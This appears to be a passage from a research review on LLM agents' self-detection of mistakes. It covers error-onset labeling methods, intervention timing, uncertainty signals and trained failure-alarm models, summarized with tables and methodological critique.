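The choice of runs alone can produce most of the disagreement. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in each of 100 runs and repairs 50 of them after one step. It completes the task in 60% of the runs with a repair and 20% of the runs without a repair. Of the 60 failed runs, 20 contain a repaired mistake and 40 contain an unrepaired one.

A researcher who looks at all 100 runs reports that the agent repaired half of its mistakes, with a median delay of one step. A colleague looks only at the 60 failures and asks which mistake led to each. The colleague passes over the 20 repaired mistakes, looks for another cause in those runs, and reports that the agent repaired none of the mistakes. Both reports are accurate, but the colleague's covers only mistakes that led to a failure.

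The kind of mistake also matters because slips usually show up sooner than mistaken beliefs. Duan and colleagues' examples include clicking or typing in the wrong place, while most of the mistakes Wang and colleagues found were poor decisions (42%) or invented facts (26%).

Hu and colleagues also studied agents operating a desktop, but looked only at failed runs. They collected 619 of these from six models, including a task for a model only if that model had failed all three attempts at it. Ten graduate researchers located the mistake that caused each failure. The mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step.

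They then restored the computer to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and let the same agent continue with its own history. Depending on the model, the desktop agents flagged a problem in only 20% to 38% of these restarts. In restarts that began immediately after the mistake, agents that flagged a problem took an average of 9 to 42 steps to do so.

Those averages also exclude runs in which the agent never noticed, so leaving out the misses can't by itself explain why Duan and colleagues' delays are so short. Part of the gap comes from comparing means with a median, since a few very long delays raise a mean. The rest probably comes from the kinds of mistakes involved. Only 19% of the 619 failures began with a slip in execution, such as a misclick or typing error. But when agents restarted immediately after the mistake, they recovered without help in 48 runs, of which 33 had begun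 with a slip and none had gone wrong through bad planning.

Rahman and colleagues also found that noticing mistakes depends on what the environment reveals. In their coding and terminal runs, agents never noticed the first mistake in 38.5% of cases. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually after an error message, and they caught one unprompted in only about one run in seven. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests pointed them to the problem and passing tests confirmed the fix. Agents in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks.

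| Study | Runs included | How often agents noticed | Delay when they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues | Successful and failed | At least 39% of errors | About 1 step, repaired errors only |
| Rahman and colleagues | Successful and failed | 61.5% of first mistakes | Not measured |
| Hu and colleagues | Tasks failed three times | 20% to 38% of restarts | Mean of 9 to 42 steps |
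| Wang and colleagues | Failed | Problem flagged in 31% of runs | Not measured |

These percentages measure slightly different things, so no single row shows how often agents notice their mistakes in general. For example, Wang and colleagues' 31% includes problems flagged by tools and other agents.

### Interrupting at once or waiting

A person or program that detects an agent's mistake can interrupt immediately or give the agent time to fix it. Duan and colleagues argue for waiting when the agent is likely to recover, since it may fix the error before help arrives.

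Their results also suggest how long to wait for an agent to repair its own mistake. On desktop tasks, an agent has a 55% chance of repairing a new error. If the error is still there after two steps, that chance falls to about 38%, because roughly half of the eventual repairs have already happened. On web tasks, it falls from 33% to about 20% after three steps. The 38% and 20% figures are estimates from the published medians, assuming that the few repairs without precise timing followed the same pattern.

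Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when interruptions help. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without an interruption, *r* the share of those that the interruption rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The gain in success rate is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

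The same reasoning applies to a single error if *p* is the chance that the agent won't repair it by itself. For a new desktop error, *p* is 0.45, so an interruption helps only if *d* is less than about 0.8 times *r*. After two steps without a repair, *p* is about 0.62, and an interruption can help even if *d* is 1.6 times *r*. Waiting two steps therefore makes a clumsy interruption much less risky, as long as the agent does nothing harmful in the meantime.

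Poorly designed interruptions can sharply lower an agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict failure, and when failure seemed likely, their system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but that figure pools steps from only 21 test tasks and may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. On a set of research questions, the interruptions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to below 39%, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most four percentage points.

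Nearly all the harm on these questions came from interruptions at the very start of runs that were on track to succeed. With another model, Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% when the agent was left alone, 54% with the trained predictor at its best setting, and 53% with a rule that allowed interruptions only after step 5.

Interruptions did help a little on simulated household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed. In a 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B, *p* was 89%, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, for a predicted gain of about 4.5 points. The largest gain in the full test was 2.8 points. So few pilot runs succeeded that the estimate of *d* is very rough.

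*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* has better evidence of cause and effect, because its researchers continued each run from the same state with and without a refresh, which interrupted the agent to let it look around again. The agent used the small model Qwen3-14B and did household tasks through text. In some runs, the software showed it an observation from two actions earlier. Across 106 tasks, when the observation was out of date, an immediate refresh rescued 17 runs and ruined 10. When nothing was wrong, it rescued two and ruined six.

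Delaying the refresh by up to four actions didn't noticeably reduce its advantage when the observation was out of date, but the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers also trained a program to decide when to refresh. It raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs and never interrupted any of the 75 runs in which the observation was correct. The errors were planted in short-range information, so the results may not carry over to a mistaken belief about the task.

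The content of the interruption may matter more than its timing. Agents using the three strongest models that Hu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rescued 18% of the failing runs without help, 24% when told that an earlier error existed, and 37% when also told its location and type. A general warning, like the one Vasudev and colleagues used, leaves the agent to do most of the diagnosis itself.

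A live monitor would have to supply that information, and current monitors often miss the problem. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents would not repair, depending on the model. But they told it which step contained the error, and they did not test interrupting the agent. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether failure was already locked in. Given the task's main requirements, it caught 29% of the cases. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they were locked in, so an interruption based on its warnings would usually come too late.

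Waiting is also a bad policy for mistakes that the next few steps won't reveal. An agent that types in the wrong field will probably see the result immediately, so there is little reason to interrupt it. More time would not have helped the agent in the wrong directory, because nothing contradicted its assumption for 21 steps. A small automatic check would work better there than waiting or a general warning. The software could print the current directory after every attempt to change it, which adds one line of output and can't disrupt an agent that is already in the right place.

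Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends trying to fix a problem it has noticed, because successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones took 12. A strict limit of five steps would cut off nearly half of the recoveries that would have succeeded. It would be safer to have the agent reconsider its diagnosis at the fifth step, and to stop it earlier only if its next action can't be undone.

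## How accurately the start of a mistake can be located

Unless researchers planted the mistake, someone has to decide where it began, and any error in that decision carries over to the measured delay before the agent notices. If they mark the start ten steps late, the measured delay is ten steps too short.

Labels can easily be that far off. In one coding run that Shen and colleagues studied, the agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it was reading the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6 it turned to a different part, and none of 32 restarts from there succeeded. The agent never noticed its mistake, so the last column below is calculated as if it had noticed at step 52.

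| How the onset was located | Onset | Delay if noticed at step 52 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest fall in the chance of success | Step 6 | 46 steps |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Step 17 | 35 steps |
| A human annotator | Step 20 | 32 steps |
| OpenAI o3 | Step 49 | 3 steps |

At step 17, the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. At step 49, it ran a test that passed.

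### Three meanings of "first mistake"

Some of this disagreement arises because "first mistake" can mean at least three things:

- **The earliest deviation that led to the failure.** Wang and colleagues recorded this step for each failed multi-agent run.
- **The step whose correction would have saved the run.** Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, used this definition for the human labels in Who&When.
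- **The step at which the agent's chance of success falls.** Shen and colleagues measure this by restarting the agent.

The second definition, from Zhang and colleagues, labels the earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if the run would succeed once that mistake was replaced with a correct action and all later actions were made correct too. Taken literally, this always selects the first mistake, because everything before it was right and everything after it would be corrected. Even a typing slip that the agent fixed one step later would get the label if it came first. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging seriousness can be subjective.

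A more practical version corrects one step and lets the same agent continue, though it may make further mistakes. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) did this for 30 of the 102 failed coding runs in its benchmark, RootSE. Annotators replaced the labeled step with a correct one, and the agent then succeeded in all 30 runs. This is good evidence that the labeled steps mattered, but not that they were the earliest ones that did. The paper doesn't report correcting other steps for comparison, or restarting the agent without a correction.

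*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the second of these controls. A model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate when the software replays the agent's original action.

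This is a fair test of a repair, but it doesn't show when the mistake began, because correcting any one of several steps may save the run. For example, a correction just before the agent issues a wrong refund could work even if the agent misread the refund policy 40 steps earlier.

### How far labels agree

Three experts each labeled a third of the failed runs in Who&When. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those in discussion with the others. Wang and colleagues later had Claude label 88 of the same runs without access to the human labels. It chose the same step as the experts in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11.

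When Claude's label was earlier than the human label, the median gap was three steps. Usually the agent's plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the human label was on the step that acted on it.

The two sets of labels were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones. The 66% partly reflects how short those runs were. Their median length was nine steps, and a random guess in a nine-step run would land within one step of the human label about a third of the time.

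In the quarterly sales report, moving the label for the start of the mistake from step 3 to step 6 shortens the measured delay from 11 steps to 8. When an agent notices a mistake quickly, a three-step shift can be larger than the delay itself. Among errors they repaired, the desktop agents that Duan and colleagues studied typically recognized an error one step after making it. If the start of such an error were labeled three steps late, the agent would seem to recognize it two steps before making it. A study that excluded these negative delays would lose its fastest detections.

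Other teams measured how well independent annotators agreed. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) labeled the error that caused each failure in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and coding runs averaging 120. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labeled every step as helpful, neutral or harmful.

| Study | What annotators marked | Agreement (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Error responsible for the failure | 0.91 |
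| Wang, Xie and Huo | Earliest decisive error | 0.78 |
| Fan and colleagues | Quality of every step | 0.77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | First mistake | 0.73 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Error responsible for the failure | 0.67 |

Two people rarely pick the same step of a long run by chance, so a κ of 0.73 for onset probably means they chose different steps in about a quarter of the runs. Studying timing also requires knowing how many steps apart their choices were, which κ doesn't measure.

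Some of these figures also come from runs where a single starting point is relatively easy to find. Wang, Xie and Huo had 364 usable failures but kept only the 102 with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may reflect several mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs and left those runs out of their analysis of first mistakes.

Labeling rules can improve agreement among labelers, but they also change where a mistake is marked as starting. Wang, Xie and Huo count a wrong idea as an error only once the agent has settled on it, not while it is comparing several ideas. Fan and colleagues label reasonable exploration as neutral. Both rules are fair to the agent, but they mark the start later than a rule that counts the agent's first step in the wrong direction.

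Fan and colleagues also label every step that depends on a mistake as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Their labels can therefore show where a mistake began and roughly how long it lasted. The annotators could see labels from three language models, which may have made them agree with each other more often.

### Why automatic locators are often late

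TrajAudit uses a language model to find the earliest decisive error in a failed coding run. The model first reads the failing test's output and predicts which phase of the work went wrong. The software hides any tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error", but the model can reopen any of the hidden output. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the labeled step in 52% of the RootSE runs and came within three steps in 66%. The same model found the labeled step in 25% of runs when it read the whole log at once.

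When TrajAudit was wrong, 81% of its choices (about 40 of the 102 runs) were too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. Across all 102 runs, these late choices alone would make measured delays nearly six steps too short on average, though a few early choices would partly offset this.

Accuracy was lowest for errors in the first fifth of a run, at 19% to 26% depending on the model, compared with 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. An agent that goes wrong at the start leaves no correct work to compare with what follows. A bad plan may also have no visible effect until the agent writes code, and TrajAudit then tends to choose the step where the effect appears. Low accuracy on early errors is a serious weakness for timing studies because natural mistakes often start early, as they did in the Who&When runs.

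Labels that place the start of a mistake too late make agents look quicker to notice their mistakes, and they affect some agents more than others. Suppose one agent tends to make bad plans and notices them after 20 steps, while another tends to click the wrong button and notices after 8. If a locator places the start of the planning errors 14 steps late and the start of the wrong clicks correctly, the measured delays are 6 and 8 steps, so the slower agent appears faster. Late labels also make it seem that unnoticed mistakes went undetected for less time than they did.

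Rahman and colleagues' results suggest why readers, human or machine, overlook the original mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of the mistakes they classified, but only 35% of those faulty actions were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. Among reasoning errors, which are harder to see, 69% were new. Mistakes also tended to cluster, with the next step wrong 3% to 5% of the time after a correct step and 40% to 58% of the time after a wrong one. A reader who misses the first mistake is therefore likely to come across another soon.

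They also asked six language models to find the first mistake in failed runs:

| Runs | Exact step | Within three steps | Mean distance from the human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | 7% to 27% | 17% to 49% | 6.9 to 14.3 steps |
| Command-line terminal | 23% to 32% | 40% to 54% | 6.7 to 8.9 steps |
| Science | 37% to 63% | 76% to 84% | 1.5 to 2.2 steps |

The science runs were much shorter, at about ten steps, so the right step is easier to identify. The mean distances combine choices that were too early with choices that were too late, so they can't be used to correct a measured delay.

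Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, on labeled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. Using Scout to choose among several attempts raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 82% to 90%. However, choosing the best attempt only requires telling good runs from bad ones, which can be done without finding the step where a run went wrong.

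### Most errors in a failed run are not the one that sank it

Qi and colleagues marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. They identified one critical error in each run, which left 331 others:

| What happened to the error | Errors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| It lasted until the end | 104 | 31.4% |
| The agent left it unrepaired, but nothing depended on it | 22 | 6.6% |

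In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count.

These failed runs had about four repaired errors each, so the first error in a run will often be one that the agent fixed. The delay between making an error and recognizing it therefore needs to be measured separately for each error. Suppose an agent mistypes a file name at step 2 and corrects it at step 4. At step 6 it makes a wrong assumption, the critical error, which it notices only at step 20, too late to finish the task. The delay is 2 steps for the first error and 14 for the critical one. Measuring from the start of the first error to the recognition of the critical error would give 18 steps, which isn't the delay for either.

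### Finding the onset by rerunning the agent

Shen and colleagues applied their restart method to an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which attempted to fix 150 software bugs. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run each task eight times, and select failed runs from tasks that the agent solved two to six times. On a task it almost never solves, there is little chance of success to lose. Only 21 tasks qualified.
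2. Rebuild each failed run by repeating its recorded commands, and discard it if any result differs. About a quarter of the runs failed this check.
3. Save the state at the start, every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that.
4. Restart the agent eight times from each saved point, with its history intact and only the remaining steps available. The share of restarts that pass the task's tests estimates its chance of success.
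5. If the chance falls by at least 25 percentage points between two neighboring saved points, restart from steps in between to narrow down the drop. Then increase the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop.
6. At the first saved point with no successes, increase the number of restarts to 24. If none succeeds, the chance is reliably below 15%, the cut-off for the point of no return. Search backward for the earliest step where this holds.

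If *V*(*t*) is the chance of success after step *t*, that step's share of the total loss is

(*V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*)) / *V*(0)

A failed run ends with a zero chance of success, so the steps' shares of the loss add up to 100%. If the chance starts at 50% and one step lowers it from 50% to 10%, that step accounts for 80% of the loss.

The 47 runs took 15,576 restarts, or about 331 per run. About 55 of those were used only to test other people's labels, so locating the drop and the point of no return took about 276. In simulations, a version with fewer saved points was equally accurate with 230 restarts per run.

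In 17 of the 47 runs, which Shen and colleagues call cliffs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total decline in the agent's chance of success. The point of no return came a median of two steps after the largest drop in these runs, compared with 13 steps in the other 30, called erosions, where the chance declined over several smaller drops. In one erosion, the chance fell from 75% at step 5 to almost nothing by step 28 while the agent pursued a wrong explanation for a bug. A failure like this has no single step that is a natural onset, so a range of steps would be a more accurate label.

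The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The step where the drop occurred was usually harmless in itself, such as reading a file, but the agent had started to follow a wrong idea.

### How far the labels are from the drop

Four language models and one human also labeled the first mistakes in these runs. The human labeled 30 of the 47 runs. The last column is calculated from the step numbers published for each run.

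| Source | Labels | Before the largest drop | At the drop | After it | Median position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 23 | 3 | 20 | Within 1 step of the drop |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 11 | 1 | 24 | 9 steps late |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 14.5 steps late |
| Human | 23 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 6 steps late |

GPT-6 Astra, the fourth model, gave nearly the same labels as GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol's median label is close to the drop only because its early and late labels cancel out, and half of its labels were more than ten steps away. GPT-6.1 Sol also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, compared with 1 of 10 for the human.

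Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the labeled steps directly, and in 64 of them the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Some of these steps came after the run was already lost, so the chance couldn't fall further. In other cases, the test may have missed a small drop because it used as few as 16 restarts on each side of the step. With 16, a true fall from 35% to 25% would look like no drop about a third of the time.

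The drop is also an imperfect reference point. When Shen and colleagues repeatedly simulated the whole procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step of the largest drop in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%. The result also depends on the agent and its step limit. When restarted agents had the full 100 steps instead of only the remaining ones, the located step moved later in 4 of 10 runs. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be points where the agent was running out of steps.

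The measured curves are still useful for deciding when to abandon a run. In 30 of the runs, Shen and colleagues identified a point where restarting looked clearly better than continuing. When they restarted the task with only the number of steps the original run had left, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. They calculated that restarting wherever one of the four models flagged a mistake would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it would interrupt runs that were going well.

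The point of no return is easier to establish than the exact onset, but it doesn't prove that noticing the mistake would have been useless by then, because the restarted agents may have failed because they still didn't notice it. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failed runs in which the agent, restarted without help, succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. Replacing one action with a correction chosen by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. To find out whether noticing could still help, researchers would have to restart the agent from the same step with and without a message identifying the mistake.

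## Confidence signals and failure alarms during software tasks

Restarting an agent hundreds of times can show where a failed run went wrong, but only after the run has failed. A monitor that raises an alarm while the agent is still working can use only the run so far. It can track the agent's uncertainty at each step, or it can be a separate model trained to judge the run as it happens.

### Three ways to measure uncertainty

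The easiest measure to collect is stated confidence, where the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 with each action. It works with any model, but the number depends on how the question is worded.

The model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If an agent writes a four-token search query with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, is 1.9. The maximum negative log-likelihood depends only on the least likely token in the query, and is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, regardless of which one it wrote.

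The third measure is disagreement between repeated runs. If eight runs of the same task give seven different answers, most of the answers must be wrong. But eight runs take eight times the computation of one, and comparing answers requires finished runs, so this measure can't detect a failure partway through a run.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these weaknesses are worse in agents. Most frontier models don't consistently provide token probabilities, repeating a long task is expensive, and stated confidence becomes inflated as the record of the run grows. The paper tested stated confidence and two token measures on customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

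### From step values to a score for the run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues describe an agent looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Over seven steps, its stated confidence was 70, 65, 60, 55, 85, 90 and 95, and it found the right person. The score for the run depends on how these values are combined:

| Rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest value | 55 |
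| Mean | 74 |
| Mean of the last five | 77 |
| Mean of the last three | 90 |
| Last value | 95 |
| Highest value | 95 |

The lowest value came at step 4, on the search that led to the answer.

Multiplying the chances that individual steps are right doesn't reliably give the chance that the whole run is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can be accurate at every step and still be wrong about the run. For example, if each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, about 60% of runs contain no error. If the errors at every step fall in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% contain no error. In the runs that Lin and colleagues measured, errors at different steps were correlated.

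Averages also don't account for what the agent learns. A question to the user or a database lookup can remove uncertainty, but the earlier values stay in the average. When Oh and colleagues plotted average uncertainty over time, it did not clearly separate failed runs from successful ones. On telecom tasks, failed runs showed a sharper drop in uncertainty toward the end than successful ones.

### Confidence halfway through a run

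Li and colleagues tested how early these signals become useful. Five open-weight models, from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered questions by searching the web and reading pages. The set included 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 from the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt.

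To simulate a live monitor, the researchers cut off each run at every tenth of its length and used only what came before. They included only runs of at least 11 steps, calculated an AUROC for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged the results. Stated confidence was the best signal throughout:

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
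| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Its mean AUROC was 0.85 at the end. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 when 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

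An alarm based on these values would be hard to use. If it went off whenever confidence was below 80 at the halfway point, it would catch 62% of failures. It would be right 68% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 62% of all runs that failed. By a rough calculation from these averages, it would interrupt nearly half of the runs that were going to succeed.

The AUROCs pool runs on different questions, so they may partly reflect how hard each question is. This makes the halfway result more striking, because even a signal that tracked only difficulty should have scored well. It also makes the 0.85 weaker evidence that an agent can tell a good run from a bad one on the same question. The researchers had eight runs per question and could have compared them directly, but they report only a comparison within three broad bands of difficulty, for one model on BrowseComp.

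The wording of the confidence question could also be a problem. In the main experiment, agents rated how likely their next action was to find useful information, not how likely their final answer was to be right. But with Qwen3.5-122B, two prompts that asked about the final answer produced the same pattern on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In the headmaster example, the agent switched twice. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students included a Nobel laureate, and finally combined the two, so its early confidence applied to searches it later dropped.

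A set of 24 text patterns, such as "let me try a different approach", was used to detect switches in approach. When checked against human labels on 200 runs, the patterns were right about nearly every switch they detected but missed about a quarter of the switches. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one detected switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. The share of runs with a detected switch was 70% on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam.

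Confidence tracked right answers more closely after the last switch. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps afterwards. The same change appeared on easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

But the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence regardless of whether it has changed direction. Comparing runs with and without a recent switch, at the same distance from the end, would separate the two explanations. Early signals were also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch, so path switching is probably only part of the explanation.

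### When noticing a dead end makes confidence look useless

Confidence that fails to predict the outcome can still show that the agent has noticed a problem. Suppose that halfway through each of 100 runs, an agent is following a bad lead in 50 runs and a good lead in the other 50. It recognizes every bad lead, reports a confidence of 20, and switches to a better one. On the good leads it reports 90. If it then succeeds in 60% of the runs in each group, the AUROC of its halfway confidence is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

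Many of the switches Li and colleagues counted may be recognitions of this kind. They didn't label mistakes or measure how long agents followed a bad lead, so their results give no detection latency.

The results may also apply only to tasks where a wrong turn is easy to undo. An abandoned web search leaves nothing to clean up, whereas a command can delete a file or change a program that later steps depend on. Li and colleagues therefore tested three of the models on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Halfway through these runs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Only half of the runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run.

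This fits the paper's explanation that early confidence is more closely tied to the outcome when work is harder to undo. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the difficulty of command-line tasks may be easier to recognize early. One model already had an AUROC of 0.76 a fifth of the way through the run.

### Intervening during the run or retrying afterwards

Li and colleagues also compared two existing ways of using confidence. One pauses the agent when its confidence drops below 80 and has it reflect and replan. The other lets the agent finish, and if its final confidence is below 90, restarts the task and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With two models on all three research benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy than pausing for a similar number of steps.

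This is useful advice for research questions, but comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A retried agent starts fresh, with a hint about which answer to avoid, while a paused agent keeps the history that may have misled it. A fairer test would restart some runs halfway through and others at the end.

Retrying also works only if the finished run can be discarded. In the quarterly sales report task, the agent emails the board at step 36, so low confidence at step 40 would come too late to stop the email. Agents that can take irreversible actions need a check before each one, even if the signal is weak at that point.

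### Repetition as a warning sign

A second model that reads the run can find warning signs that don't show up in the agent's confidence. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read the opening parts of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and judge the risk from behavior such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's judgments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's judgments.

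In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) build repetition into a measure they call relational uncertainty. Their method links each step to earlier steps that it repeats, extends or responds to, and passes uncertainty along the links. A link to a repeated step has a strength of 0.95, and a link to the previous step has a strength of 0.35. Links weaken by 20% for each step of distance beyond the first. Before other adjustments, a search that repeats one from three steps earlier is linked more strongly to that search (0.95 × 0.8² ≈ 0.61) than to the previous step.

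In failed runs, the highest-risk steps appeared throughout the run instead of clustering near the final answer. On scales from 0 to 1, these steps averaged 0.98 for repetition and 0.88 for stagnation. Ma and colleagues conclude that failures often begin in intermediate steps and spread to later steps that depend on them.

Their evidence doesn't show where the mistakes began, though. They chose each high-risk step by a calculated score rather than by finding a mistake there, and they don't report the same figures for successful runs. An agent often repeats itself because it is already stuck, so the repetition may start well after the original mistake.

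The method predicted outcomes slightly better than the other methods for all six models tested. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, which was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of the next-best method. It also did better than the other methods when given only the opening steps of MiniMax-M2.7's runs.

### What counts as an early alarm

Researchers who train separate alarm models use different reference points to measure how early an alarm comes. Suppose the agent in the sales example never asks about fiscal quarters, so its 40-step run fails. An alarm at step 13 is ten steps late if measured from the mistake at step 3, but 27 steps early if measured from the end. Measured from the end, an alarm at step 2 is 38 steps early, even though the agent hasn't yet made the mistake.

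*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures when alarms are raised relative to the mistake. Its alarm model, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, checks the run after every turn and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the step and agent responsible.

The researchers trained and tested it on AFTraj-2K, a collection of 1,158 clean and 1,114 failed runs by teams of agents. They created all 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 mathematics failures by planting a mistake in a run that had originally succeeded. For natural failures, they used five calls to GPT-5.4 to propose where the decisive mistake was, and at least two of three further calls had to confirm it.

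In the first stage of training, the model saw pairs of partial runs, one ending just before a mistake and the other one turn later, just after it. It learned to raise an alarm only on the run that included the mistake. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for naming a step close to the labeled mistake and penalized it for false alarms and misses. A version trained on the same labels by ordinary imitation raised false alarms on 38% of clean runs, compared with 2.4% for the two-stage version.

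The table shows when the first alarm came in the 163 failed test runs. The counts were calculated from the published percentages. The three general-purpose models received the same partial runs but had no special training.

| Alarm model | Before the mistake | At the mistake | One turn later | Later still | No alarm | False alarms on clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentForesight | 3 | 50 | 44 | 28 | 38 | 2.4% |
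| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43 | 68 | 22 | 9 | 21 | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 56 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 85.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73 | 49 | 15 | 3 | 23 | 67.9% |

GPT-4.1 rarely raised an alarm late, but it raised one on 86% of clean runs. Half of its alarms on failed runs came before anything had gone wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught more mistakes immediately than AgentForesight did, but it interrupted 43% of clean runs. AgentForesight's median delay was one turn, not counting the 38 failures it missed.

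The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 2.4% in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained tool errors, and real agents often make mistakes and repair them. Three of the model's four false alarms came on mathematics runs in which an agent was correcting itself. The runs were also short, averaging about 11 turns. At the same rate per turn, a clean run of 100 turns would have roughly a 19% chance of a false alarm.

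The researchers also tested whether the alarms could rescue failed runs. The software rewound the run to just before the step the alarm model had flagged, gave the agent the diagnosis, and let it continue. This rescued 107 of the 163 runs with AgentForesight, 98 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72 with GPT-4.1. But many of these runs had succeeded before the researchers planted a mistake, so replaying the affected turn without the diagnosis might have rescued many of them too. The experiment didn't test this, and it left out the clean runs that false alarms would have disrupted.

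### Alarms trained only on outcomes

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains an alarm model using only whether each run succeeded, because labeling mistakes is expensive. After every step, a small neural network estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. With a horizon of three, only the last few steps of a failed run count as examples of imminent failure, while with an infinite horizon all of them do.

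They set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it, and tested the model on web, customer-service, command-line and general agent tasks. Averaged over horizons, the model caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The first alarm had an average lead of 0.15 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the end of the run. With longer horizons, alarms came earlier, but the model sometimes caught fewer failures.

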